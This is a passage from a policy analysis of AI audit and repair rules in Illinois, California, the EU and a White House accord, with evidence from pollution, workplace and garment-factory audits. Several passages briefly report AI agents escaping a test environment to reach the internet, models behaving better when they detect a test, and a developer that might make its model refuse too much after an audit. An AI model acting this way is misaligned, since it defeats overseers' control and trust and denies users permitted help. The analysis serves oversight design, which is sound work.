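Under the text of the act, the state receives a redacted copy of the audit report, though law firms' summaries have differed on whether it receives the full one. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted version, and send the redacted version to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. If those officials ask for access to the report, the developer may still make the redactions that the act permits.

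The confusion may come from a different section, which exempts unredacted audit reports in the state's possession from freedom-of-information requests. That exemption would protect a full report that officials had obtained some other way, such as through a lawsuit, but it does not require the developer to hand one over.

A developer can redact whatever is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. A developer has good reason to hide the exact requests that got past a filter. But it would also be tempted to hide the 14%, and officials with only the redacted copy would struggle to judge whether that redaction was necessary. A better rule would let officials read everything and keep the sensitive details from the public.

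The next year's auditor will be better placed than the officials to follow up on the findings. The developer must keep the full report for as long as a frontier model is deployed plus five years, and must give its auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the work. A new auditor could therefore read the old findings and check whether the developer had addressed them, although the act does not require this. The developer may restrict note-taking and copying, which could slow the check.

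An employee responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents can report a violation of the act to the attorney general, and the developer may not retaliate. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation and the actions taken. An employee who reported the faulty filter through this channel would be entitled to those updates, but the auditor who found the fault would not.

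### California: rules for auditors, not for repairs

Unlike Illinois, California doesn't require developers to commission audits, but auditors will have to follow rules on what they report. Newsom signed those rules, AB 1405, on the same day as SB 813, the law on verification organisations. Under AB 1405, an audit report must include the audit's scope and objectives, its results with supporting documentation, and remediation measures, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

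A written remedy makes it harder for a developer to claim later that it did not know what to do. If the auditor proposes the remedy, though, AB 1405 creates the conflict of interest that ISO/IEC 17021-1 avoids.

The law's sanctions apply to auditors. According to the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), California's Government Operations Agency can investigate an auditor, remove it from a public registry, and refer it to the attorney general. The summary mentions no sanction for a developer that ignores the remediation measures.

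AB 1405 applies to audits of the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law. SB 53 requires developers to follow their own frameworks, so an audit of whether a developer does so would probably count. A test of how well a model can hack would probably not count unless it was part of such an audit.

The law bars auditors from negotiating for a job with the developer while they take part in a covered audit. This would have prevented one situation that Bak-Coleman criticised, in which a member of METR's team was discussing a job with Anthropic while assessing the company. An earlier version of the bill also barred auditors from taking a job with the developer for 12 months after the audit. Legislators dropped that restriction, so an auditor could join the developer before anyone had checked the repairs.

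AB 1405 gives the agency until January 1, 2029, to set up the registry, and from that day nobody may sell or conduct a covered audit without registering. Governor Newsom's Executive Order N-9-26, issued on September 18, requires the agency to complete key work on the registry by December 1, 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. That is 13 months before the AB 1405 deadline, but the ban on unregistered auditors still starts in 2029. The stronger rules that Newsom promoted in November remain proposals.

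### The European Union: power to order a repair

The EU's AI Act does not require developers of general-purpose models to undergo an annual outside audit. The European Commission can investigate these developers itself, and it gained the power to enforce its decisions on August 2, 2026.

Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents and information from a developer. If these do not settle whether the developer complies with the Act, or if there may be a systemic risk, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92. It can appoint independent experts to do this and ask for access to the model, including its source code. Under Article 93, the Commission can then require the developer to meet certain legal duties, reduce a serious risk the evaluation revealed, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before the Commission requires any of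 these measures, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers commitments on systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding.

The Commission can fine a developer that refuses these measures, even though the Act calls them requests. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could pay up to €300 million, far more than Illinois could impose for a single violation.

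The Commission could use these powers to test the faulty filter in the invented case, require a better one, and keep the model off the EU market in the meantime. However, it does not have to do any of this when an auditor reports a failure. Article 93 also sets no standard repair deadline and does not require a re-test, although the AI Office could evaluate the model again.

By early December 2026, the Commission did not appear to have fined a developer or restricted a model under the Act. Its powers to do so were only four months old, and before imposing a fine it must share its preliminary findings and hear the developer's reply. It may have asked developers for information without announcing it.

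The Commission's power to demand information could also make audits in Illinois more useful. If the Commission needed an audit report to judge whether a developer complied with EU law, it could presumably ask for the unredacted version. European officials might then read findings that Illinois officials had seen only in part.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company should have four layers: internal controls that monitor its models, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator that assesses them, and an independent board committee that oversees the whole arrangement.

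Unlike SB 315, the accord explicitly covers repairs. According to the wording in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, the company's internal team should ensure "that any issues are remediated", and its board committee has a similar responsibility. The outside auditor assesses whether the controls work, but the accord does not call for it to verify repairs afterward. The company does not have to publish the auditor's findings.

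National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* explains that the accord is not legally binding, carries no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance. The accord also contains no detailed standards for what an auditor must test, so a company could keep its promise by commissioning a narrow audit that was unlikely to find anything serious.

The original accord had no deadlines. Members of the administration's AI task force met the six companies on December 3 and set deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, which quotes a White House statement.

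| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety; announce a process for introducing internal controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls; aim to hold a meeting of the independent board committee to review compliance |

These dates are for setting up the system. Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that there is no deadline for completing an audit, so a company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract. There is also no deadline for repairing a fault.

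The schedule also leaves little for the board committees to review. Even an AAL-1 audit takes at least a few weeks, so an auditor hired at the end of December may have nothing to report by January 31. The auditor may also start work before the company has set the minimum standards for the controls under audit.

The administration's new Super Intelligence Force was to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of its creation on October 4, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The report would therefore be due around the beginning of February 2027. It would be a convenient place to disclose which companies had met their deadlines, but nobody has promised that it will include this information.

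A company that publicly promised an audit and never had one done might face a claim under consumer-protection law, which forbids deceptive statements. The claim would be harder to win if the company had only said it would "aim" to meet a target. The accord is unlikely to replace the audits in Illinois, because SB 315 lets a developer comply through an equivalent federal rule only if that rule requires independent audits, and the accord does not require anything.

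### Can directors be personally liable?

Scott Kupor, a member of the task force, has claimed that directors who ignore an auditor's concerns face personal liability. If he is right, the accord would have some force even without penalties, because it presents the auditor's findings to particular directors. US company law supports his claim only in extreme cases.

Directors' duties come mainly from state law, and the leading cases are from Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated. In the *Caremark* case of 1996, a Delaware court held that directors must try in good faith to set up a system for learning about serious compliance problems. In 2006, the state's supreme court held in *Stone v. Ritter* that directors can be liable if they set up no such system at all, or if they have one and consciously fail to oversee it, for instance by ignoring clear warnings.

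In either situation, the person suing has to show that the directors acted in bad faith, meaning they knew they were failing in their duty. Carelessness is not enough, and Delaware allows companies to shield directors from paying damages for it. Courts also give directors wide freedom in business decisions, even those that turn out badly.

Shareholders who sue directors for poor oversight usually lose, but they have done better when safety was central to the business. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a suit against directors of the ice-cream maker Blue Bell after contaminated products killed three people. The board had no committee or regular procedure for overseeing food safety. A Delaware court also allowed a claim against Boeing's directors in 2021, after two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people. The parties settled for $237.5 million, which insurers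 paid.

Suppose the invented developer's board committee receives the auditor's report in March. If the committee asks management for a repair and the repair fails in May, its members face little legal risk, because they took the warning seriously. They would probably also face little risk if they disagreed with the auditor for reasons they honestly believed and recorded. They would face far more risk if they read the report, did not discuss it, and approved another release knowing that it broke the law.

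The accord alone would not make such a release illegal. But SB 53 already requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks, and SB 315 will do the same from 2028. A director who knowingly approves a breach of the framework may therefore be approving a breach of state law, which Delaware law does not protect as a business judgment. Kupor's claim is stronger when the law requires developers to meet the auditor's criteria, and much weaker when the auditor has found only that a control falls short of good practice.

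Even a successful suit would do little for the public directly. Shareholders normally bring these cases on behalf of the company, which receives any damages. Somebody harmed by an AI system would need a different legal claim. Cases also tend to come only after a disaster has caused the company a large loss. The threat of a suit may make directors read an audit report carefully, but it is not a dependable way to get a particular safeguard fixed by a deadline.

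### California's suit against OpenAI

A state can act without waiting for an audit. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, before any of the state's new rules for auditors had taken effect. Separately, SB 53 lets the state's attorney general seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer, including when the developer breaks its own framework.

A state that sues a company can use the court's authority to obtain internal documents and take sworn testimony, powers that few auditors have. A company that defies a court order can face further penalties. A settlement could also include terms that SB 315 lacks, such as a deadline for repairs and an independent expert to check them. The FDA obtained similar terms in its 2024 consent decree with Philips Respironics.

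In a lawsuit, the state has to show that the company broke a law, but an auditor can report a dangerous weakness that is legal, and can do so before it hurts anyone. A lawsuit can also take years, and the weakness may remain the whole time unless a court grants a temporary order.

Audits could make lawsuits easier to bring. A published report that lists material deviations would show the attorney general what to investigate, and a finding that remained open for a second year would be evidence that the company knew about the fault. This gives developers a reason to repair faults early, but also to argue over the report's wording and redact as much as they can.

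### The duties compared

| Instrument | Must the developer fix what an auditor finds? | Deadline for the fix | Who verifies it | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Not as such, but it must comply with its framework | None; it must publish the report within 30 days | Nobody by requirement; the next annual auditor could | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation, through the attorney general |
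| California AB 1405 (registration from 2029) | No; the auditor's report must include remediation measures | None | Nobody by requirement | Sanctions apply to auditors only |
| EU AI Act (enforceable since August 2026) | Yes, if the Commission requires a measure | None fixed by the Act | The AI Office or experts it appoints, if it evaluates again | A fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; restriction or recall |
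| White House accord (voluntary) | It has promised to | None | The company's internal team and board committee | None |
| Delaware company law | No, but directors may not knowingly disregard their duties | None | Nobody | Damages, usually after a serious loss |
| A lawsuit by a state | If a court orders it or a settlement includes it | Set by the court or settlement | Possibly a court-appointed or agreed expert | Penalties and court orders, depending on the law involved |

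### Should work stop until someone verifies the fix?

Nothing in the table requires an automatic pause in training or release after a failed audit. The EU could restrict a model's release, but only after the Commission decided to act. Bodkin and colleagues' scheme would make the pause automatic.

The Hugging Face intrusion is a good argument for such a rule, since OpenAI's agents reached the internet again a day after the company resumed testing with an incomplete repair. Outside verification would at least have delayed the restart. A verifier who looked for other routes to the internet might also have found one, though that is far from certain because the agents used previously unknown flaws.

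A pause in sales also gives the developer a financial reason to fix a fault quickly. Suppose a faulty product earns $2 million a day. The maximum penalty in Illinois for a first violation is $1 million, or half a day's income, so the company loses little by leaving the fault alone. If sales stopped for 90 days, it would lose $180 million, and each day cut from the repair time would save it $2 million.

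The same figures show why a pause can backfire, since a company facing a loss of $180 million will fight the finding. Auditors also make mistakes. If a developer undergoes ten audits a year, each with a 5% chance of wrongly reporting a serious fault, and each such report triggers a 90-day pause, it would be paused for an average of 45 days a year because of false findings. Quick appeals would reduce that time but not eliminate it.

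Competition is another objection, and Anthropic gave it as a reason for weakening its commitment to pause. A law covering every large developer would mostly resolve this where it applied. But it would not bind developers elsewhere, and a government that feared falling behind them might suspend the rule, much as the Pentagon suspended most outside CMMC assessments.

Pausing a release can keep customers on a more dangerous system, for example when the new version has a better filter than the one already on sale. An auditor should therefore compare the new release with what people would use instead.

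The fault determines whether the developer should pause training, release or internal use. A weak misuse filter is mainly dangerous once outsiders can use the model, so the developer could keep training and only delay the release. If agents can escape their test environment, delaying the release achieves little because the danger is already inside the company. The developer should stop the affected agents and any training that gives them the same tools. It can usually save a training run and resume it later, so the main losses are time and idle computers.

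A compulsory pause is easiest to justify when the fault could cause severe harm and the pause covers only the work the fault affects. A missing signature or an out-of-date policy would need only a deadline and a follow-up check. Stopping all of a company's training after any failed audit is harder to justify, because most of the loss would come from halting work unrelated to the finding.

Any such rule also needs a deadline for the verifier, because qualified auditors are scarce. Lifting the restriction automatically after a missed deadline would be risky, because the developer could cause the delay by withholding access. It would be safer to let a regulator send a substitute verifier within, say, ten working days. In the meantime, the developer could make a limited release only if the original fault could not cause severe harm.

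## Whether audits followed by repairs improve safety in other fields

Fining a developer or delaying its releases is worthwhile only if audits and repairs make its systems safer. AI audits are too new for anyone to have measured this, but economists have studied similar schemes in factories, other workplaces and accounting. Most of the better studies find an improvement, usually a modest one, but some schemes clearly failed.

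### Gujarat: changing who hires the auditor

The best experiment on third-party audits took place in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there have had to commission an audit every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the plant's air and water, recommends improvements and sends a report to the state's pollution regulator. Normally, each plant chooses and pays its own auditor.

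In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to change the audit system for 233 of 473 plants, chosen at random. They assigned each of these plants an auditor by lottery and paid the auditors a flat fee from a central pool. Independent engineers repeated 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were close to the engineers'. The other 240 plants kept the existing system.

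Near the end of the experiment, engineers also checked some of those 240 plants and found that audits under the ordinary system were highly unreliable. Auditors had reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but 59% of the engineers' readings exceeded it. Most of the auditors' figures fell just under the limit, which suggests the auditors were inventing numbers that would not attract attention. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit would have cost roughly 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant.

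Across all pollutants, auditors in the ordinary system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The reform cut that share by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly at plants in the reformed group, so the improvement came from the new rules and not just from better auditors joining the scheme.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The drop came mainly from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The estimated drop in pollution also depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group.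 It shrank to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, though they had good reasons to think those readings were real.

The regulator's enforcement pattern probably explains why only the worst polluters cleaned up. When a plant was less than 50% over a limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off its utilities in under 10% of cases. When a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, the regulator did so in over 70% of cases. An honest report was therefore likely to have serious consequences for a very dirty plant but not for one slightly over the limit.

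The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they cannot tell how much each one contributed. Reported pollution did jump when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. The experiment lasted only two years, and the engineers might have started colluding with the auditors over a longer period. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate benefits of $7,300 per plant against costs of $1,300, under some strong assumptions.

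The reform is good evidence that honest audits can reduce harm when a regulator punishes bad results. But it did not add a repair plan or follow-up checks of repairs, so it did not test the full process from finding a problem to confirming that it was fixed.

### Random inspections of dangerous workplaces

Workplace safety inspections come closer to an audit followed by repairs, because an inspector who finds a violation can order the employer to fix it and impose a fine. The inspectors work for the government, so these are not third-party audits in the usual sense. But some agencies have chosen which workplaces to inspect at random, which makes it much easier to measure the effect of inspections.

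*Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 firms in dangerous California industries that were randomly inspected between 1996 and 2006 with 409 similar firms that had not been inspected. In testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) reported that inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% and the cost of compensating injured workers by 26%. The improvement appeared to last at least five years. The researchers found no sign that inspections harmed jobs or sales, though their estimate for sales was too imprecise to rule out a fall of about 8%.

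Levine and his colleagues measured injuries using insurance claims, whereas earlier studies had relied on logs that employers keep. Inspectors often tell employers to keep better logs, and injuries can then appear to rise because the employer is recording more of them. At very large manufacturing plants, reported injury rates more than doubled in the late 1980s after the federal regulator fined a few plants millions of dollars for poor records. Counts of AI incidents can likewise rise after an audit because the developer is reporting more of them.

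The California study was not quite a randomised trial, because the researchers lacked the full list of firms from which the state had drawn its sample and had to build their own comparison group. Inspectors also had some discretion to skip firms that the state had selected. The US Department of Labor's review, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, rates the study's causal evidence as moderate.

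A later study of federal inspections used a proper lottery to select workplaces and included many more of them. Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a summary by the study's funder, covers 13,251 of the most hazardous US workplaces between 2001 and 2010. Selection for inspection reduced serious injuries by an average of 3% over the year of selection and the next three years. For workplaces that inspectors visited, the reduction was 4%, or 0.8 injuries per inspection. If inspections had no effect, chance would produce a result at least this large about 7% of the time, so the evidence is suggestive but not strong.

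The same researchers later estimated, in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a reduction of 9%. The earlier 4% estimate has the advantage that the researchers chose the method in advance. But it probably understates the effect, because inspectors visited 24% of the unselected workplaces within the next three years. The true figure may well be between the two.

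Li and Singleton (2017) also found evidence of a benefit, using a different method. In *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety*, they used a cutoff in the federal programme, above which inspections became much more common, to estimate that an inspection prevented about 1.6 serious cases per 100 full-time workers. In the published version, the effect was clearest in manufacturing and weaker in health services, possibly because a factory can put a permanent guard on a machine, while a hospital depends more on staff lifting patients correctly every time.

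### Bangladesh before and after Rana Plaza

Workplace injuries are common enough to count, but the most serious fears about frontier AI are about rare disasters. The garment industry in Bangladesh is a closer comparison, though the evidence is much less rigorous.

On April 24, 2013, the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka, which housed five garment factories, collapsed and killed at least 1,138 people. A few months earlier, the German certification company TÜV Rheinland had audited one of the factories, Phantom Apparel. *More for show than safety*, by ECCHR, a human rights group that has criticised the audit, says the audit report described the quality of the building's construction as good. TÜV Rheinland replied that nobody had asked it to inspect the structure, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Social audits in the textile industry*.

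Both claims can be true, and together they make the audit more troubling. A buyer could have been reassured by the report's statement about the building, even though the auditor had not examined whether the building was structurally sound.

Clean Clothes Campaign, a garment workers' advocacy group, lists two other disasters at factories that auditors had declared safe. A fire at Ali Enterprises in Pakistan killed over 250 people in September 2012, and one at Tazreen in Bangladesh killed at least 112 that November. A factory can therefore pass an audit and still have conditions that kill hundreds of people. These cases can't be used to estimate how often audits miss serious dangers, because the campaign chose them for their terrible outcomes.

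Cracks appeared in the Rana Plaza building the day before it fell, and a television channel broadcast pictures of them, but the factories opened the next morning anyway. Even a perfect structural audit would not have protected the workers unless someone had the power to keep them out.

After the collapse, clothing brands and trade unions signed the Accord, a legally binding agreement. Independent engineers inspected factories and published the results with a repair plan for each factory. Brands had to make sure that their suppliers could afford the repairs, and they had to stop buying from factories that refused to make them. In 2020, a new body, the RMG Sustainability Council (RSC), took over the inspections.

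Factories have had about seven follow-up or other safety inspections for each initial one since 2014, based on figures in the RMG Sustainability Council's *Monthly Report April 2025* (2025). The table gives some of the results to June 30, 2026, from the council's *Remediation Progress Rate Report* (2026). The first row covers 156,325 fire, electrical and structural findings at 1,773 factories.

| Type of finding | Repairs verified by inspectors | Verified, or reported by the factory and awaiting a check |
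|---|---|---|
| All fire, electrical and structural findings | 81% | 88% |
| Electrical safety | 92% | 95% |
| Fire alarms and detection | 55% | 66% |
| Fire suppression, such as sprinklers | 52% | 63% |
| Boilers (counted separately) | 13% | 73% |

Despite the overall rate of 81%, progress was slow on some of the systems that matter most in a fire. In 2023, The Daily Star's *10 years after Rana Plaza disaster* reported a similar pattern, with the highest completion rates for easy steps such as removing collapsible gates. Easy repairs can still save lives, since a locked gate can trap workers, but the overall rate counts a gate the same as a sprinkler system.

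The difference between 13% and 73% means that nobody independent has yet confirmed most of the boiler repairs that factories have reported. Regular follow-up inspections of boilers began only in June 2025, so the difference does not show that factories lied.

The RSC's results for the most dangerous boilers are more impressive. Of 641 boilers with critical faults, factories had repaired 51%, temporarily shut down 36% and permanently shut down 13%. On these figures, none of them was still running with a known critical fault.

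The Accord did not originally cover boilers. Its organisers began a pilot on boiler safety only after an explosion at the Multifabs factory, according to Clean Clothes Campaign's *Failing workers by design*. The Accord's engineers had inspected that factory, and TÜV Rheinland had audited it. The Accord was a much better inspection scheme than the Rana Plaza audit, but it repeated one of that audit's mistakes by leaving out the part of the factory that later failed.

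Factories in Bangladesh made a very large number of repairs under the Accord, a binding scheme, but comparing the country before and after it can't show how many lives the Accord saved. Rana Plaza also prompted other reforms, including a government programme and a separate scheme run by North American brands, and there was no similar group of unaffected factories to compare against. The figures may also leave out some of the most dangerous workplaces. The Financial Express' *Multinational renovation push after Rana plaza tragedy* mentions 800 to 1,000 factories that none of the three main initiatives inspected.

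Even the completion rates are hard to compare over time. The Daily Star reported that factories had corrected 91% of the faults from initial inspections by January 2023. In the June 2026 figures, that rate was 81%. The Accord's steering committee changed how the rate is calculated at the start of 2026, according to International Accord's *Bangladesh Factories*, so the lower figure does not necessarily mean that safety got worse.

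*Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* (Boudreau, 2024) provides better causal evidence on a narrower question. Boudreau worked with 29 clothing companies that agreed to enforce a Bangladeshi law requiring safety committees of workers and managers. She randomly chose 41 of 84 factories for enforcement. Compliance with the law improved significantly, and physical safety and awareness improved slightly. In a 2020 version of the study, Boudreau reported that the gains came from well-managed factories. Badly managed ones did not become safer or more compliant, and their workers became less satisfied with their jobs. Pressure from an important customer may therefore do little for a company that cannot organise a repair.

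### Checking the auditors of company accounts

Research on the PCAOB's inspections of US audit firms provides evidence on the effects of checking auditors. Researchers cannot easily tell whether a company's accounts are accurate, so they use indirect signs of audit quality, such as how often auditors report serious weaknesses.

Some foreign governments have refused to let the PCAOB inspect auditors in their countries, so researchers could compare auditors open to inspection with those who were not. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) found that auditors open to inspection reported more weaknesses in their clients' controls and issued more warnings that a client might not survive. Their clients also manipulated their earnings less. The two groups of auditors had looked similar before inspections began, but countries that block inspectors may differ in other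 ways that affect audits.

DeFond and Lennox (2017), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, looked more directly at how audit firms respond when inspectors find deficiencies. When inspectors found more deficiencies in a firm's audits of internal controls, the firm afterwards gave more clients an adverse opinion on those controls, as one would hope if it had been too lenient. They also explain why inspections might have failed to improve audits. Inspectors might pick unrepresentative cases, and audit firms might resist expensive repairs because stricter auditing can lose them clients.

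Investors seem to trust companies' accounts more since the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board began overseeing auditors. *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, by Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, found that share prices responded more strongly to earnings announcements after the oversight began. Greater credibility is valuable, but investors could be wrong about how much the audits had improved.

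Banks have to estimate how much they will lose on bad loans. *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Accuracy of Accounting Estimates?* found that these estimates became more cautious but less accurate after inspectors criticised the way auditors checked them. The auditors appeared to be protecting themselves against the next inspection, perhaps because an inspector is more likely to criticise an estimate that is too low than one that is too high.

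An AI developer could respond in the same way by making its model refuse too much, which is another reason for a remediation plan to limit wrongly blocked requests.

### Features that go with real improvement

None of these studies tested each feature of an audit scheme separately, but comparing the schemes gives some clues.

| Feature | Gujarat reform | US workplace inspections | Bangladesh Accord | PCAOB |
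|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the inspector | Researchers, by lottery | The government | The Accord, later the RSC | The PCAOB |
| What the auditee could lose | Its water and electricity, or its right to operate | Money, through fines | Orders from all the member brands | Reputation, money or registration |
| Published findings | No | Yes | Yes, with repair plans | In part |
| Help with the cost of repairs | No | No | Yes, from brands | No |

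In all four schemes, the auditee could not choose its inspector and could lose something important if it performed badly. The failed audits lacked these features or had only weak versions of them. Plants in Gujarat's ordinary system hired their own auditors. The Rana Plaza audit came from a buyer's side rather than the factory's, but it had no binding repair plan.

The pattern within Gujarat makes the case for a credible sanction especially strong. Auditors became more honest about plants at all levels of pollution, but mainly the plants at risk of losing their electricity became cleaner. If honest information alone were enough, plants slightly over the limit should have improved too.

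Some evidence also supports re-checking auditors' work. At plants outside the Gujarat reform, auditors reported more accurately after engineers recently checked one of their clients. Duflo and colleagues treat this finding as tentative. They also argue that higher fees alone would probably have achieved little, since auditors could have kept the extra money and continued to invent readings.

The evidence that publicity helps is weaker than one might expect. Earlier research that DeFond and Lennox cite found little evidence that US companies leave an auditor after it receives a bad inspection report. Publishing repair plans in Bangladesh probably helped unions and brands pressure factories, but those brands had also signed a contract. Publicity may work best when a report's readers can act on it.

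The effect of funding repairs is harder to judge because only the Accord provided money for them. The slow installation of sprinklers suggests that expensive work can be delayed even when customers are supposed to help pay for it. Frontier developers can usually afford to repair their safeguards, so lost time is likely to be a bigger obstacle for them than cost.

### How far the evidence applies to AI

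The size of these effects can't be carried over to AI. A 9% reduction in injuries is a good return on a workplace inspection that costs a few thousand dollars. But if a model posed a serious risk of catastrophe, reducing that risk by 9% would leave nearly all of it. An injury rate is also an average over many small accidents, and a company can reduce those without making a disaster much less likely.

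The hazards in these studies were also better understood than those of frontier AI. Engineers in Gujarat measured airborne particles with standard equipment. They compared the result with a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre, which was the same at every plant and did not change during the experiment, whereas auditors of frontier AI have no such limit.

Repairs to AI systems may also not last as long. A machine guard that an employer installs after an inspection can protect workers for years, while a repaired AI filter may be out of date within weeks. Fixing problems in the developer's organisation is therefore more likely to bring lasting benefits than patching one model.

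Auditors in Gujarat arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could have run its pollution controls just for the day. An AI audit can be misled in the same way if the model behaves better when it detects a test. Surprise visits help at a factory, but unannounced tests help less with AI because the model may still detect a test from its content.

The finding most likely to apply to AI is that auditors report too favorably on companies that hire them, because it depends on the auditor's incentives and not on the technology. Frontier developers and their auditors do have stronger reputations to protect than a small textile plant and its auditors. Duflo and colleagues accept that concern for reputation may do more to keep auditors honest in markets with few firms, but they point out that it did not keep financial reporting reliable in the United States.

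Random assignment would need some changes for AI, because very few organisations can audit a frontier developer, and some of them specialise in biology or cyberattacks. In Gujarat, any of the 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment could measure the same pollutants. A regulator of AI developers could draw the auditor at random from a shortlist of those with the right skills and no serious conflict of interest. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where an auditor needs a long time to learn how a client works, as is the case with AI companies.

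Re-checking could work even better for AI than it did for pollution. The waste water leaving a plant may change between the auditor's visit and the engineer's, so their readings may differ even when both are accurate. An AI developer can store the exact build the auditor tested, so a second team can repeat one in five of the tests on it. The model's answers would still vary somewhat by chance, but large differences would be hard to excuse.

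However, more honest audits may achieve less in AI if developers that fail have as little to lose as the Gujarat plants that were only slightly over the limit. That is a real possibility because the penalties in Illinois are small.

It will also be hard to find out whether AI audits work. Suppose six frontier developers agreed to an experiment in which a lottery assigned three of them to strict audits. There are 20 ways to choose three companies from six, so even if audits had no effect, the three audited companies would be the three safest one time in 20. A benefit as small as the one from workplace inspections would be impossible to detect. Developers also copy one another's methods and hire one another's staff, so the unaudited companies might improve as well.

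Comparing companies that volunteer for audits with those that refuse would be even less reliable. Levine illustrates the problem with a US programme that admits only workplaces with injury rates below their industry's average. If 100 firms adopted a useless safety method and the programme admitted those whose injuries happened to fall, its members would look safer than average and seem to have improved. A certificate for AI developers that pass an audit would create the same illusion.

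A more promising experiment would compare audit findings instead of companies. Suppose auditors recorded 200 moderately serious findings across several developers. An outside body could verify the repairs for a randomly chosen half, while developers reported their own repairs for the rest. A year later, testers who did not know which group each finding was in would check all the repairs. If 80 of the 100 verified repairs still worked, compared with 60 of the other 100, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about 8 to 32 percentage points.

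That interval would be somewhat wider in practice, because findings at the same company are not independent. The lottery would also have to exclude the most dangerous faults, since leaving them unchecked for an experiment would be wrong. But the experiment would isolate the effect of follow-up verification, which none of the studies in other fields has done.

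## What outside audits have changed at AI developers so far

The best-documented improvement after an outside audit of AI products came in face analysis, several years before anyone audited a frontier developer. Since then, outsiders have tested and criticised frontier developers many times. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* alone lists 15 evaluation reports between March 2023 and September 2026, 12 of them in partnership with the developer. But a report usually covers a new model, so it can't show whether the developer fixed a fault in the previous one.

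### Face analysis: a re-test with names attached

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three products that classify a person's gender from a photograph, made by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii. They used 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. All three products were least accurate on darker-skinned women, and the researchers named the companies when they published the results.

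Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test on the same photographs in August 2018 and added systems from Amazon and Kairos. The table gives the results from their paper *Actionable Auditing* (2019).

| Company | Named in the first audit? | Errors on darker-skinned women, 2017 | Errors on darker-skinned women, 2018 | Errors on all faces, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
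| Megvii | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |

The photographs included 271 darker-skinned women, so Microsoft's product went from roughly 56 mistakes to four. Chance cannot explain a drop that large.

Amazon and Kairos, which the audit did not name, help rule out the possibility that the named companies improved only because all face-analysis software was improving quickly. If it was, Amazon and Kairos should have improved too, yet in 2018 their error rates were still close to those of the named companies a year earlier. The same comparison would be useful for frontier AI, where safeguards also change quickly. If a developer's filter improves after an audit, the auditor can learn more about whether the audit caused the improvement by testing the filters of developers it did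 not audit than by retesting the repaired one.

Raji and Buolamwini could not measure whether Amazon's and Kairos's products had improved, because nobody had tested them in 2017. The products might have improved a great deal from an even worse start. The comparison also covered only five companies, and the researchers did not choose the named ones at random. Because they reused the same photographs, a company could have tuned its product to that kind of picture. New photographs of people in other jobs, taken in worse light, would have been a harder test.

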